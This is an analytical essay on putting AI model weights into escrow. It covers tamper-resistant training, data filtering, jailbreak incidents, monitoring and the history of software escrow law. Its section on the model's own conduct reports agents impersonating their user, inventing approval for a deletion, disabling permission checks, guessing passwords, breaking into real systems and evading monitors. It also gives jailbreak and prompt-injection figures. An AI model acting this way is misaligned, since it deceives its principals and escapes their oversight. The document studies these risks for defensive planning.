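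Developers have mostly tried to protect the model's refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, further training aimed at harmful behaviour can undo ordinary safety training within dozens of steps (a step is one small update of the weights). Some researchers have designed training methods to resist tampering, and often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same models, the best resist for only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

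These defences fail partly because their designers prepared for too few kinds of attack. A defence trained against one form of fine-tuning may fail against another, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet properly tested these defences against compression, distillation or model merging. An escrow customer could routinely compress or distil the model.

A developer can at least choose a better method of ordinary safety training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models by three methods and examined how each implemented refusal. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

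| Training method | Harmful requests answered (StrongREJECT) | Jailbreaks answered (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitating good answers | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitating good answers with reasons | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Comparing good and bad answers | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Training the model to compare good and bad answers gave the strongest protection but made it refuse almost a third of the harmless requests chosen to sound alarming. Teaching it the reasons avoided this excessive refusal but left it open to jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability, and allows small corrections, but none of the methods achieved all three.

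Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better against tampering than tamper-resistant training. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that the resulting models knew much less about biological weapons and resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for the best tamper-resistant training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. O'Brien is also an author of Casper's survey, so the assessment is not independent.

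Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack using thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would still need suitable text to train on, and it isn't clear how hard that is to obtain. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible. It is much more convincing as protection against the hospital's own mistakes, because training on discharge letters will not teach a model virology it never learned.

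Another important limit of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, for example from a textbook or a scientific paper, the filtered model could answer questions about it effectively. A beneficiary that connects the model to a web search or a library of journals gives it back some of that information. A filtered model may search less well than an unfiltered one, as a person without training in biology searches less well than an expert, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. One method that makes a model "unlearn" a subject after training did protect against information in the prompt, but tampering with the weights removed that protection.

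Data filtering can also fail outright. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that others could do with it. According to Casper and colleagues, the researchers who ran those tests also found one version of data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The details of the filter probably matter a great deal, and developers seldom publish how much data they remove.

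OpenAI's worst-case tests are still a good template for testing escrowed models, because they give some idea of how a model could behave after someone alters it. Refusal scores only measure its behavior as the developer left it. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, and gpt-oss was the only one with a worst-case test. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. Closed developers run similar tests on helpful-only versions of their models, but these don't show how much more an attacker could teach the model.

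Filtering appears to work when a developer removes a whole field of science, but less well for narrow topics. Hacking is especially difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to exploit bad software, so a customer can't expect a useful coding model to be ignorant of attacks. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* also discarded many harmless documents, and a hospital using the model might need information from some of them.

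The developer also has to decide before training whether to filter the data, since knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A customer that wants filtering has to choose a model whose developer already did it, because it can't ask for a filtered copy of an existing model when it negotiates an escrow contract. It can also ask for evidence that the filtering still works after fine-tuning.

Even a perfect filter would not help the patient who has stopped eating. She needs a model that recognises her distress, doesn't calculate calories for her and steers her towards help, and removing knowledge from a model doesn't teach it to do these things. They depend on the same kind of training that fine-tuning has been shown to disturb, so she has the most to lose if the hospital trains the model on its discharge letters and then checks only the letters it writes.

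## Records of running services: monitoring, repairs and the model's own conduct

A beneficiary can rerun a developer's tests and rebuild its filters, but a safe service also needs staff who, after launch, read reports of new attacks, retrain classifiers, ban users and check whether the model itself is misbehaving. Anthropic has published much about this work, though it chooses which episodes to describe.

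### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order was an export control and also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

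The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only reached into the safety margin, a conclusion in which it had an obvious interest. The government kept the order in force for 18 days.

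Anthropic still worked with the government and Amazon to train a new classifier to recognise the technique. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

Those 19 days would give a hospital that relied on Fable 5 a good reason to want escrow, but the order might well have stopped the escrow agent too, since sending the weights to Lyon would have meant exporting a model that Anthropic could no longer offer there even as a service. A hospital that already held the weights could have kept using the model, either without filters or with the ones that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed.

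### What the repair needed

Anthropic repaired the classifier and describes no change to the model. Weights deposited in July would therefore probably have been identical to those deposited in early June, and the beneficiary could not have learned from them that anything had gone wrong.

The repair began with an outside report. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, where researchers submit security flaws, to collect jailbreaks of Fable 5. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels round the clock. Researchers like to test famous products, but few will attack a hospital's private copy or know whom to tell if they break it.

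Someone then has to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. A beneficiary could use the scale for free, but to rate a jailbreak against existing tools, it would have to run other models on the same task, as Anthropic did with the Amazon material.

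Retraining also takes skilled staff. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. A beneficiary can't hire on that scale, but it could make smaller repairs if the deposit included each classifier's written rules and training examples along with its weights. Without those rules and examples, its engineers would have to start again.

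Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days, including traffic from customers who reach its models through another company's cloud. Its staff also use this stored traffic to find new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

That plan only works if someone is watching. Suppose an attacker needs n attempts to find a jailbreak, and each attempt carries a chance d that the monitors notice and ban the attacker. Then

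chance of finishing before a ban = (1 − d)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught and banned, an attacker who needs 500 attempts has about a 0.7% chance of finishing. If nobody is watching, the attacker will always finish, whether it takes 500 attempts or 5,000. On a public service the attacker's chance is higher than 0.7%, because attackers open new accounts after a ban. Still, a filter that takes hundreds of tries to break gives much less protection on an unmonitored server than on a monitored one.

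A hospital whose only users are its own doctors may recover much of this. Its doctors can't easily open new accounts. If one of them triggers the filter repeatedly, the hospital could lock that doctor out until a colleague has read the log.

Developers' staff also miss things. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's assessment, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. So the service that a beneficiary loses was imperfect, though a beneficiary with fewer staff would probably take longer to notice such a gap. The hospital could detect one with little effort by sending its filter a few known bad requests every day and raising an alarm if any got through.

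### Bans and disrupted campaigns

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, about 3,800 a day, and receiving 35,000 appeals. These figures are old. They also cover every kind of violation, so most of the accounts may have had nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a much smaller group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose them because it knew enough about what their owners had done. It recorded 13,873 separate actions, about 17 per account, and the owners of 67.3% of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

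All these numbers count detections. In simplified form:

bans = (abusive accounts × share detected) + innocent accounts banned by mistake

If misuse halved while detection became twice as good, the number of correct bans would stay the same. A ban also doesn't necessarily prevent harm, because the user may already have done the damage, may have been incapable of doing any, or may move to another company's model.

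Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from hacking to biological misuse. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and sellers of commercial spyware. One group ran a network of fake dating apps to defraud users, and others built surveillance systems to identify dissidents. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't representative of ordinary misuse.

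Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. This is weak evidence that the newest models are safe, because Fable was on general sale for only about two months of the period, and attackers may have found the older models cheaper or easier to misuse. Every Fable user in those months also faced filters that a beneficiary may not have.

In one of the biology cases, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The research aimed to change how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades the immune system. Grant applications are respectable academic work, and staff at university hospitals write them all the time, so a similar request could easily come up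 there. If it reached a bare model, only the model's safety training could stop it, and that training is weakest when a technical request shows no sign of bad intent.

After each disruption, Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. A beneficiary would have to arrange to receive this intelligence. It matters most if the beneficiary puts the model on a public website, because an unmonitored copy of a strong model would attract people whom other services have already banned.

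### The model's own conduct

The model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions, might depend much less on the developer's staff than banning users does. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the underlying model is the same, not from another full set of tests. By that reasoning, an escrowed copy should behave like Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

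The assessment of the 5.1 models gives this argument some support. Anthropic mostly tested the model itself, with various system prompts and surrounding software, rather than finished products such as the Claude app. When it included the filters and fallback models, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The fallback models' answers may be less harmful, but on this measure a beneficiary would lose nothing by not having the filters.

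The same doesn't necessarily hold when somebody tries to hijack the model. In one coding test, an automated attacker hid instructions in material that the model had to read, and 56.87% of its attempts succeeded. Extra probes that inspect such material cut this to 12.80%. Every successful attack was on the fallback model, while Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without being hijacked once. This doesn't show that the bare weights are immune, because the cybersecurity filter had diverted about 64% of the requests to the fallback, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled those. In a separate browser test with the probes off, 8 of the 29 successful attacks were on Fable 5.1 itself.

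An escrowed copy of a model also keeps any faults in its weights. In part of the 5.1 training, the model operated a computer through its screen, and some exercises showed it a login page without giving it a password. These exercises inadvertently rewarded it for guessing common passwords, such as "admin123". Anthropic then built a test from tasks without this flaw. In that test, Mythos 5.1 and the other Claude models tested tried to obtain credentials every time they met a login page, and Mythos 5.1 attempted a more serious hack in about 20% of runs.

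Anthropic audited all its computer-use exercises and found that around half rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed those exercises from future training runs, which should help later models but can't change Mythos 5.1. A ministry that received Mythos 5.1's weights from escrow and used them to run an agent on its filing system should expect the agent to try passwords whenever it reaches a locked page.

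The argument from shared weights shows that two copies behave alike, but not that they behave well. To argue that the model behaves well, Anthropic relies on a long chain of reasoning in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Some of the report's claims are about the model, for example that it is unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour is very unlikely. Others are about the company's precautions, such as monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent can do little damage), which Anthropic expects to prevent much of the harm if the model misbehaves. After a release, the claims about the model still apply to an unaltered copy, but the claims about precautions apply only if the beneficiary has comparable ones.

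In October, METR reviewed that report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

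The review was fairly brief and was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

Their explanation, that the risk is low mainly because the model's capability is limited, is reassuring for an escrow customer. If the low risk had depended mainly on the company's precautions, a release would remove much of the protection, but weights on a ministry's server don't become more capable by themselves. The ministry could still make the model more capable by connecting better tools or training it further, and the reassurance doesn't extend to a newer model.

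The limits may also be disappearing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. If a contract adds each new model to the deposit, the reasons for trusting the last model may not apply to the new one.

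### Who would notice?

An automated system that reads records of Anthropic staff's use of Claude found cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around restrictions to finish a user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response, and a long task may need hundreds). The model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no sabotage or long-term deception.

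In one case, a staff member told the model to post a code review. The model passed the job to a second copy of itself, which refused because it had no direct instruction from the user. The model then started another copy and, posing as the staff member, claimed to have written the review personally and said not to ask again. Auto mode, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions before they run, blocked the command.

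The table compares this with other cases from the system card and from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| What the model did | What stopped it | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Posed as the user to get a review posted | Auto mode | Automated reading of records |
| Invented a quotation from the user to approve a deletion | No block reported | Automated reading of records |
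| Tried to start another agent with permission checks off | Auto mode | Automated reading of records |
| Used a flaw in a test environment to read files outside it | Nothing | An outside testing partner |
| Broke into real organisations' systems during tests (four incidents, several Claude models) | Nothing | Searches of stored transcripts |

If a ministry's agents produced 100,000 completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean ten such cases daily. The true number could be lower, because Anthropic gives 0.01% as an upper limit, or higher, because its system counts only the cases it detects. Most would be trivial, but some could be serious, such as an agent inventing approval to delete the wrong archive. Without something like auto mode, the ministry might not find out until somebody looked for the files.

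Outsiders caught some of the most important cases. One partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment, then searched its own older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic rated the episode as minor because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test, but acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed both this case and the more serious break-ins.

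The break-ins are a closer parallel to an escrow release, because the models were running without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic ships with its products. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. A ministry's engineers could make the same mistake, and the model would have no reliable way to detect it.

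Anthropic took several attempts to find all four incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious.

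Few beneficiaries could search on that scale, but they would also have far fewer transcripts to read. A ministry could use a second model to review its agents' logs and have staff check whatever it flagged. The ministry should keep those logs for longer than the 30 days that Anthropic keeps customers' traffic, because under that limit a record of the January incident would have been deleted long before August. Monitoring may also become less reliable with newer models. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing a hidden side task without detection, which the company treats as weak evidence of this trend.

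The beneficiary can prevent more harm by limiting what the agent can do. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete any, even if someone forges an approval. The ministry enforces such limits through its own computer systems, so it can set them up while the developer is still in business and keep them after a release.

### How a frozen model ages

Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. If a developer has closed, the beneficiary will keep using the same weights while attackers continue to learn.

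The number of known jailbreaks for a frozen model can only grow, and attackers can develop them on other models. For example, the DeepSeek jailbreak carried over from V3.2 to V4 Pro, and browser attacks that testers developed on Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes worked against later Claude models running without extra safeguards. Direct measurements of how quickly such attacks accumulate are hard to find.

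But a model's dangerous abilities become less exceptional as other models catch up. In the Amazon episode, for example, the bypass of Fable 5 gave an attacker almost nothing new, because even Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower on capability gain once anyone can get the same help elsewhere, though it may score higher on ease of use and on how easily people can find it as the technique spreads.

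A rough formula combines the two effects:

extra harm = chance of getting past the protections × what the model adds to freely available tools

The figures below are invented. They compare a beneficiary that runs a good filter from escrow but never updates it with a beneficiary that runs the model without a filter. Most good jailbreaks can already get past the unfiltered model.

| Time since release | What the model adds | Chance of success: old filter | Extra harm: old filter | Chance of success: bare model | Extra harm: bare model |
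|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1.0 | 20% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.90 |
| One year | 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Two years | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.09 |

With these numbers, the bare model is most dangerous on the first day. The filtered model becomes more dangerous at first, because its filter weakens faster than other models catch up, and then becomes less dangerous. If the filter held out longer, or open-weight models improved faster, its danger might fall from the start. Either way, the beneficiary has the most reason to spend money on protection in the first year or so, when it may also be busiest getting the system to run at all.

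The Amazon episode gives this argument only limited support. Weaker models could find the flaws in that report because finding them took only routine defensive skill. The episode doesn't show that weaker models will soon match the working exploits that Mythos 5.1 wrote for Firefox, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

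The formula also covers only people who want dangerous help and could look for it elsewhere. Improvements in other models don't make a ministry's files less valuable, so nothing offsets the new ways of hijacking its agent, and the agent becomes less safe every year.

For the hospital patient who has stopped eating, the main change is that the model's knowledge goes out of date. Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, so it will lack any drug warning issued after that unless the hospital supplies it. The patient isn't trying to jailbreak the model, and better models don't help her if the hospital doesn't run them.

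Regular updates to the deposit would keep the model's knowledge current and include repairs to its weights, such as training without the faulty login exercises. They would also give the beneficiary, on the day of release, the developer's latest hacking abilities before the rest of the world had caught up. A ministry that wants a capable agent may accept that risk, while a hospital that chose a less capable model for its letters would get current medical knowledge with less of it.

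## What software escrow has failed to hand over

Software developers sometimes fail to update an escrow deposit even when their contract requires it, and a released deposit can disappoint the customer in many other ways. Companies have used software escrow since the 1970s, according to *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004), an article on the website of EscrowTech, which sells the service. Most of the problems that lawyers and escrow agents have described since then could recur with model weights, and several would be harder to notice.

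### From deposit to release

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into object code, which the computer runs. Customers usually get only the object code. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to the recipe. A customer who has only the meal can't make it again if the restaurant closes. Developers keep source code secret because competitors could learn from it. *Software Escrow in Bankruptcy* (Conley and Bryan, 1985) explains that developers may also lose trade-secret protection if they hand it out freely.

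*Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, Baldia's guide for lawyers, describes the usual escrow procedure. The developer sends the agent the source code with build scripts, documentation and third-party software, and adds updates later, perhaps every 60 days during a custom project or with each new version. When the customer believes that a release condition has occurred, it writes to the agent, who usually tells the developer within five business days. The developer then usually has 30 days to send "contrary instructions", a statement that the condition hasn't occurred or that the developer has fixed the problem. If the developer doesn't send these, the agent releases the deposit.

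The customer can also pay the agent to check the deposit beforehand. ASIS's *With IT You Get Escrow* (2005), by an executive of the escrow company Iron Mountain, describes three levels of verification. The agent first checks that the files are readable and free of viruses, then compiles the code, and finally tests whether the program works fully. A customer who stops at the first level doesn't learn whether the code compiles. Under Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), no test amounts to a warranty that the deposit is complete or usable.

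Escrow can work well. Trans World Entertainment, an American music retailer, had 12,000 listening kiosks in its shops that ran on software from a tiny company called Fullplay Media Systems. After Fullplay filed for bankruptcy, Trans World got the code and kept its kiosks running, according to Business 2.0's *Keeping your source code safe* (2006). Trans World had paid to have the deposit verified, and it needed the code to maintain kiosks that were already running, which is easier than starting a system from nothing.

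### How often deposits fail

Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of escrow deposits were incomplete and that 92% needed additional input from programmers. If both figures describe the same deposits, at least 26% were complete but still unusable without a programmer's help.

Iron Mountain's *Escrow Verification Services FAQ* reported that over 76% of deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete, and a vendor directory's profile of the company put the share at 80% to 90%. Iron Mountain sold verification, so it had a reason to publish alarming figures. "Incomplete" could mean missing a manual or missing half the program. The figures also don't measure how often released deposits failed, because a customer who finds a gap during verification can have the developer fill it.

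An independent count of failed releases is hard to find, partly because releases are rare. *Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) criticised the agents' limited liability and advised buyers to beware. It also argued that escrow may be unnecessary, because releases are rare, most software has a short life and open source was spreading. But when releases are rare, few deposits get a real test. Releases also tend to cluster. SCL's *Shoring-up Escrow* cites figures from NCC Group, another escrow seller, showing that releases in early 2009 were 220% above similar periods of 2008. In a recession like that one, many customers would be looking for the same kind of engineer at once.

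Mezrich's point about short lives applies more strongly to AI models, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after three months. A hospital that could switch to another company's model for its discharge letters within a week would have little need for escrow, and someone would still maintain the new service's filters and monitoring. Escrow makes more sense for a ministry that has built years of work around one model, or that fears losing access to every foreign supplier.

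### Missing, outdated and borrowed parts

Verification has uncovered some expensive gaps in deposits. ASIS describes a national retailer whose deposit included licence keys for adding cash registers to its shops, but the keys couldn't activate any more machines. Another deposit had no build instructions, and having them written cost $80,000.

Build tools can also become unavailable. EscrowTech advises that a deposit needn't include a compiler that anyone can buy, as long as it names the exact version, but warns that old tools may become hard to obtain. An unchanged deposit can therefore become incomplete over time.

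Deposits also fall behind the program the customer is using. EscrowTech notes that updating may be a low priority for the developer. Contracts can make this worse. When negotiating one, a supplier may offer updates only at the customer's request and no more than once a year, according to SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2000). SCL suggests keeping the previous version in escrow as well as the current one, in case the newest contains errors.

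Some software includes parts that the developer doesn't own. EscrowTech gives the example of a word processor whose spell checker comes from another company. The developer may not have the spell checker's source code, or may have no right to deposit it. Escrow London's template requires the developer to get the owner's written consent to the deposit, but after a release the customer must get its own licence to use the component. The developer can therefore meet its obligations under the contract and still leave the customer without the right to run the whole program.

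Many of these gaps begin in the negotiations. According to SCL, customers often treat escrow as an afterthought and accept the supplier's standard form. A supplier may also keep a single deposit for all its customers under a master agreement, and Morgan Lewis, a law firm, warns that the master agreement's terms may not match what an individual customer has negotiated. The US Defense Department's training slides, *Commercial Software Licensing* (DoD ESI), describe terms that give the developer a better incentive to get the deposit right. The customer tests the deposit, has any faults corrected, and pays the licence fee only once the deposit complies.

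### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

After a release, the customer still has to rebuild the program. Escode's *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021), from another escrow seller, lists the steps: read the files and documents, recreate the developer's programming environment, compile the code, produce a working program, install it and run it. Someone at the developer probably did this every week but may never have written down how.

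Escrow London's template therefore requires the developer to deposit the names and contact details of staff who understand the product. The list helps only if those staff are willing to work for the customer. EscrowTech is optimistic, since programmers from a failed company may need jobs, and suggests that several customers could hire them together. For that to work, the contract must let outside contractors use the code.

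Morgan Lewis (2014) recommends asking at the start whether the customer has, or wants to have, the expertise to host and maintain the code. If not, the firm says, the customer may choose not to negotiate for escrow.

### Disputed releases

A developer that still exists can easily delay a release. Under Escrow London's template, the customer must send a sworn or notarised declaration with supporting facts. The developer can stop the process by emailing a certificate that no default occurred or that it has cured the default. The agent then keeps the deposit until both sides agree or an arbitrator decides, normally from documents alone.

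Even without an objection, the customer has to wait. The template gives the developer ten business days to respond and the agent another ten to deliver, which is about four weeks in total. Baldia's usual periods add up to more than five weeks. A retailer can keep running its existing software during that time, but a hospital whose model ran on the developer's servers would have to do without it.

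Raymond describes an alternative called demand release. The agent hands over the material as soon as the customer asserts that a condition has occurred, and the developer must dispute it afterwards. This would suit the hospital, but a developer of a model with dangerous abilities has good reason to refuse, because a court can order the hospital to delete the weights but can't recover a stolen copy.

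Unpaid fees can also prevent a release. Escrow London won't release anything until it is paid what it is owed, and Baldia notes that agents can usually end the contract for non-payment. A developer close to insolvency may well stop paying, so SCL advises customers to secure the right to pay the fees themselves.

### Bankruptcy and section 365(n)

Customers often want escrow in case the developer goes bankrupt, but bankruptcy law can block the release. In an American bankruptcy, a trustee, or the company's own management acting as one, looks after the company's property for the creditors. Copies of the source code outside the company lower the price a buyer would pay, so the trustee may want them back. A bankrupt AI developer's weights could be its most valuable asset.

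Conley and Bryan described three ways the trustee of a bankrupt software company could keep escrowed code from the customer. The trustee could reject the escrow contract if both sides still had duties under it, claim the code as the company's property, or rely on the automatic stay, which stops others from taking the company's property after it files for bankruptcy.

Two court decisions of the 1980s showed how serious these risks were, although neither concerned source code in escrow. In *Lubrizol* (1985), a bankrupt company rejected a technology licence it had granted. Raymond explains that the court's test ignored the harm to the customer, which lost the use of the technology and could only claim money from the bankrupt company. In *Computer Communications* (1987), a buyer called Codex ended a contract for computer equipment and software after the seller filed for bankruptcy. The court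 held that Codex needed permission to end the contract even if it had a valid reason, and Codex had to pay punitive damages.

Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence, the customer can choose to keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy. Those rights include any under a "supplementary" agreement, such as an escrow contract, so the customer can collect the code from the escrow agent and the trustee may not interfere. If the customer makes a written request before the trustee has decided whether to reject the licence, the trustee must perform the contract or hand over the material it holds, as far as the contract provides, and must not obstruct a release by the agent.

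The section secures access to the code but not the developer's help with it. According to the law firm Finnegan, rejection frees the developer from maintenance, training, new releases and warranties. The customer must keep paying licence fees, and Morgan Lewis warns that if the contract charges a single sum for licence and support, the customer may have to pay all of it without getting support. Raymond adds that the customer has a right only to material that physically existed on the day of the filing.

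An AI customer would keep its right to the weights and to any classifier files the developer had already deposited. Monitoring, human review and retraining after new jailbreaks are services, so the developer could stop providing them. If the developer's engineers repaired a classifier a week after the bankruptcy filing, the customer would have no right to the repaired version.

Raymond, writing in 2007, also doubted that the most common release condition, the developer's bankruptcy filing, was enforceable. Section 365(e) invalidates clauses that change a contract solely because of such a filing, and 365(n) doesn't clearly override it. Raymond suggested tying release to the trustee's rejection of the licence or to a serious breach of the maintenance agreement. VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, recommends using triggers such as the end of business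 operations and stating that the escrow agreement is supplementary to the licence. Under the Defense Department's slides, the customer must terminate the contract for cause before a release, which could be risky after a bankruptcy filing, given what happened to Codex.

The trustee may also keep the licence and perform it, or transfer it to another company. The customer might then get no code and have to accept service from a company it didn't choose. That might be the safest outcome for a hospital if the new company also took on the filters and the people who maintain them.

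Section 365(n) is American law, so it would be little help to a hospital in Lyon if a French developer failed. A court would have to decide whether the law covers model weights, but it probably does, because the Senate's report on it gave source code and genetic material as examples of what a customer could collect.

### Hosted software

Most escrow law assumes that the customer already has a working copy of the program. With hosted software, the program and the customer's data are on servers that the developer controls, usually rented from a cloud company. The source code may be useless without the databases, settings and accounts that the program uses.

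Escrow London's template is meant to solve this by having the developer deposit the passwords and keys to its cloud accounts as well as the source code. The agent also receives regular copies of the customer's database. After a release, the customer can take over the accounts or copy their contents. But the deposited passwords stop working if the developer changes them without sending the new ones, and the cloud company's terms still apply. Escrow London accepts no liability if the cloud company withholds access, as it might if the developer has stopped paying its bills.

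Such an arrangement has worked at least once, according to Escode's *Release Event Case Study*. A financial institution used a hosted system for its staff's healthcare costs and other benefits, and kept it running after the vendor went into administration. Escode sells this kind of escrow and chose which case to publish.

Taking over live accounts could preserve more of a model's safety than receiving files, because the filters would already be running and connected. This would suit a small developer that runs a separate copy of its system for each customer, but a large developer serves thousands of customers from shared systems and couldn't give one hospital control of them.

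### RegisterFly

Sometimes customers need a new operator as well as the old one's records. RegisterFly was a registrar, a company that sells internet domain names to the public. *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007), by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, estimates that RegisterFly managed about a million names for at least 100,000 customers. The company's owners fell out, its systems stopped renewing names reliably, and customers reported losing hundreds or possibly thousands of them.

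ICANN sent two employees to copy the registration data, but RegisterFly refused them entry. Levine (2007), in *Registerfly Victims Really Stuck*, wrote that ICANN was supposed to hold escrowed copies of every registrar's customer data but had never set up the system. In a later message quoted by Fergie (2007), in *Interesting new dns failures*, Levine pointed out that registrars' contracts had required escrow since 2000, yet ICANN was only just looking for companies to provide the service.

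In March 2007 RegisterFly handed over part of the data. Some of it was of limited use because many customers had registered through anonymous proxy services, so the records didn't show who owned the domain names. When ICANN decided to end RegisterFly's accreditation, RegisterFly took the decision to arbitration, and ICANN couldn't transfer all the names to another registrar while RegisterFly remained accredited. On 9 May ICANN obtained a contempt order against RegisterFly for failing to provide complete data.

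On 29 May, the registrar GoDaddy agreed to take over the names, along with the data behind the available proxy service. Other companies also helped, according to ICANN (2007). The registries, which keep the master list for each ending such as .com, worked to keep names from lapsing, and two gave up considerable fees. Another registrar, Tucows, supplied data for free. A complete escrow deposit would have shown who owned each name, but someone would still have had to renew the names and answer customers. GoDaddy already had the systems and staff to do that.

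ICANN later arranged standby operators for registries. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* explains that such an operator takes over temporarily if a registry risks failing at any of five critical functions. These are answering name look-ups, registering names, running the public directory, depositing data in escrow, and maintaining DNSSEC, the digital signatures that show a look-up is genuine. Nominet, one of the standby operators, gives the thresholds as four hours of downtime for look-ups or signatures and 24 hours for registration or the directory. ICANN can therefore act on a measured failure without waiting for the registry to go bankrupt.

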